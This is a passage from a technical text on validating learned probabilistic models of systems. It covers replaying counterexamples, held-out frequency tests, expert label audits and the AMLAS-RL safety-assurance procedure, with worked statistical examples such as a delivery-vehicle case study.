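The intrusion detector did not react to attacks with few flows, gave a warning at medium levels and moved towards "Alert" only at high levels. Ayoughi and colleagues checked 18 combinations of requirement and traffic level for each of two kinds of attack, using machines built from different inputs. The machines gave the same verdict in 34 of the 36 cases. In the other two, one machine's verdict differed from that of two others. Ayoughi and colleagues note that the majority supports the result, but this support is weak because all three machines came from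 the same recordings. The verdicts may differ because "high" and "low" describe different situations for different inputs, which an engineer could check by finding the moments in question.

One requirement was that the detector should step down from "Alert" to a warning state when an attack stops. This requirement was vacuous in every machine and at every traffic level because the recordings contain no moment when the detector was in "Alert" and the traffic was normal. Ayoughi and colleagues explain that a vacuous result can mean that the test environment was too narrow or that the system always leaves the state earlier. Until someone finds out which is true here, the check provides no evidence about recovery after an attack.

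MELA learns deterministic models, in which each state and input lead to exactly one next state, so two recordings with the same inputs and different outcomes conflict. MELA first divides the ranges more finely, then deletes recordings until no conflict remains. It deleted only 0.1% of the recordings in these studies, but in a safety analysis the deleted recordings could be the ones that contain accidents. A probabilistic learner would keep them and assign a probability to each outcome.

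The comparison with the unmerged tree also works for Markov chains. An engineer can use the counts in AALERGIA's tree to calculate the share of recordings that violate a property within a given number of steps, then compare it with the learned chain's probability of a violation within the same number of steps. If the property has no step limit, the recordings may end too soon for any comparison.

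### Replaying a path

A counterexample shows a test team which situations to reproduce, on the system or in a simulator. Because the outcomes are random, the team has to repeat each situation many times. If the path "clear, near, collision" has probability 0.04, there is a 36% chance that 25 trips will all avoid it. Starting next to a person, where the model gives a collision probability of 0.1, is more efficient. If 29 such approaches all end safely, the true probability is below 0.1 with 95% confidence.

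The smallest counterexample is good for explaining a violation but inefficient for confirming one. If the model is right, showing that collisions exceed the limit of 0.05 would take about 7,200 trips counting only those on the first two approaches, and about 1,000 trips counting all of them.

Replay can reveal nonexistent transitions, wrong probabilities and wrong labels. For instance, a video might show that a "collision" was the robot brushing a curtain. But replay cannot reveal a danger missing from the model, because the team only tests paths in the model. A simulator built on the same assumptions as the model will repeat the model's mistakes. Nobody can replay a path through the sepsis model on patients, so the closest substitute is to look for the same sequence in hospital records.

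*Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* presents ProbBBC, a method that automates replay. ProbBBC learns an MDP by experimenting with the system, and a model checker finds the policy that makes a given event most likely. ProbBBC then runs this policy on the real system and tests whether the observed frequency differs from the predicted probability. The policy depends on the current state, which the real system may not reveal, so ProbBBC tracks the state by following the inputs and outputs through the learned MDP. If the two differ, ProbBBC looks for a trace that demonstrates the difference and uses it to improve the model. If it finds none, it tries random inputs.

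In experiments on benchmark systems, ProbBBC's estimates were usually close to the true probabilities. However, it tests the policy that is worst according to the learned model, so if a danger is missing from the model, ProbBBC will find it only if that policy or the random inputs happen to trigger it.

### Comparing frequencies on new runs

An engineer can also set some recordings aside before learning the model, then compare the frequencies in them with the model's predictions. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* also calls for test data that are separate from the learning data, and for evidence about every operating scenario. If 3 of 30 new trips end in a collision, the 95% interval for the risk is 0.02 to 0.27, which includes both the predicted 0.0625 and a risk four times as high. If the true risk were 0.107, as at the busy sites, the engineer would need about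 270 trips for an 80% chance of detecting the difference from the prediction.

The overall collision rate also can't reveal badly merged states, because a chain built by counting transitions in finished runs reproduces the recorded rate however the states are grouped. New trips from the same mixture of sites will therefore match the chain too, apart from chance. A mismatch can reveal sampling error or a change in conditions since the first recordings. To find badly merged states, the engineer has to compare predicted and observed rates for smaller groups, such as individual sites or trips that have already included three safe approaches. This is much like testing the Markov property. Holding out whole sites also shows whether the model works at new ones, which holding out random trips does not.

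Wrong labels can pass this test. If the bumper sensor misses a quarter of all collisions, it does so in both the old and the new recordings, so the two frequencies match.

### Labelling without seeing the model's labels

People who know the system can test the labels by judging a sample of recorded situations without seeing the model's labels. At least two people should judge each situation independently. If they often disagree with each other, the label needs a clearer definition.

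The sample should include enough situations without the label. Suppose the model labels 500 of 10,000 camera frames "near" and the other 9,500 "clear", and experts examine 100 of each, taken from different trips. They see a person nearby in 90 of the "near" frames and 4 of the "clear" ones, so they agree with the model on 93% of the sample. Scaled up to all 10,000 frames, however, this gives about 450 frames correctly labelled "near" and 380 wrongly labelled "clear", so the model misses almost half of the frames with a person nearby. Because this estimate rests on only four "clear" frames, the true share could be from about 19% to 68%, and the experts should examine more "clear" frames.

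For MELA, an expert confirmed that the results matched their own knowledge of the intrusion detector. People tend to approve what they are shown, so this would be stronger evidence if the expert had predicted the detector's behaviour before seeing the results.

This test can detect wrong or vague labels but not wrong transition probabilities. The experts also cannot judge what the recordings do not show, such as a person behind the camera, and they will not report a danger nobody asked them about.

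### Verification as part of a safety argument

These tests produce separate pieces of evidence, which somebody has to combine into a case that the system is safe. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, describe a procedure for this called AMLAS-RL. It adapts AMLAS, an existing method for other kinds of machine learning, and has six stages. Each stage produces an argument and the evidence for it:

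1. **Scope.** The team describes the system and its operating environment, and decides which safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these into requirements that the developers can implement.
3. **Data.** They justify the source of the training data and write plans for training, testing and verification.
4. **Learning.** The developers train the policy, record their decisions (including the reward function) and run their own tests.
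5. **Verification.** An independent team tests the policy according to a plan that the developers have not seen, and uses formal methods where possible.
6. **Deployment.** The team tests the whole system in realistic scenarios and keeps a log of erroneous behaviour.

Stage 3 of AMLAS-RL requires data that are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. These criteria come from the survey in which Ashmore and colleagues asked for "contextually relevant" evidence. A simulator used for training must reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating environment and provide the same kind of input as the real sensors. AMLAS-RL also requires verifiers to assess whether a formal model still captures the important elements of the system, but Imrie and colleagues do not prescribe a test for this.

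Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. It must succeed with probability at least 0.6, hit an obstacle with probability at most 0.1, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The verifiers ran 500 trials with random starting positions and 250 that began close to the obstacle. They also built a Markov chain from another 5,000 trials, with states that record the vehicle's situation, its energy and its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones.

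| | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Hits the obstacle | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle meets its requirements according to both the random trials and the model checking, but that it fails the goal and unsafe-zone requirements when it starts near the obstacle. They recommend returning to stage 3.

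The agreement is weak evidence of the chain's quality. All 5,000 of the chain's trials ended at the goal, in a collision or without energy, so if the verifiers used plain frequencies, the 60.4% is just the share that reached the goal. A more demanding test would compute the success probability from the chain's states near the obstacle and compare it with the 57.6% from the separate trials.

The evidence for the goal requirement is also inconclusive. The success rate over 5,000 trials was 60.4%, with a 95% interval of 59.0% to 61.8%, which includes the 60% limit. If the rate stayed at 60.4%, it would take about 40,000 trials to show that it is above the limit. The apparent failure near the obstacle is just as uncertain, since a rate of 57.6% over 250 trials has an interval of roughly 51% to 64%.

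The verifiers checked the average number of steps in unsafe zones, although the requirement sets a limit for each mission. If half of the missions spent 35 steps in unsafe zones and the others spent none, the average would be 17.5, below the limit of 20, but half of the missions would exceed it. With a counter for these steps in the state, the query `P=? [ F unsafe_steps>20 ]` would give the probability that a mission exceeds the limit.

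The printed properties also have two state codes swapped. The paper defines code 2 as a collision and code 3 as reaching the goal, but its formulas require a probability of at least 0.6 for code 2 and at most 0.1 for code 3. Taken literally, they require the vehicle to crash on most missions. The reported results suggest the researchers used the correct codes in their program. Replaying one path that ends in code 2 would reveal such a mistake.

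All these trials took place in a simulator, which Imrie and colleagues assume captures the vehicle and its environment perfectly. They plan to repeat the study with a physical robot, where differences between the simulator and reality could change both the transition probabilities and the situations the vehicle encounters.
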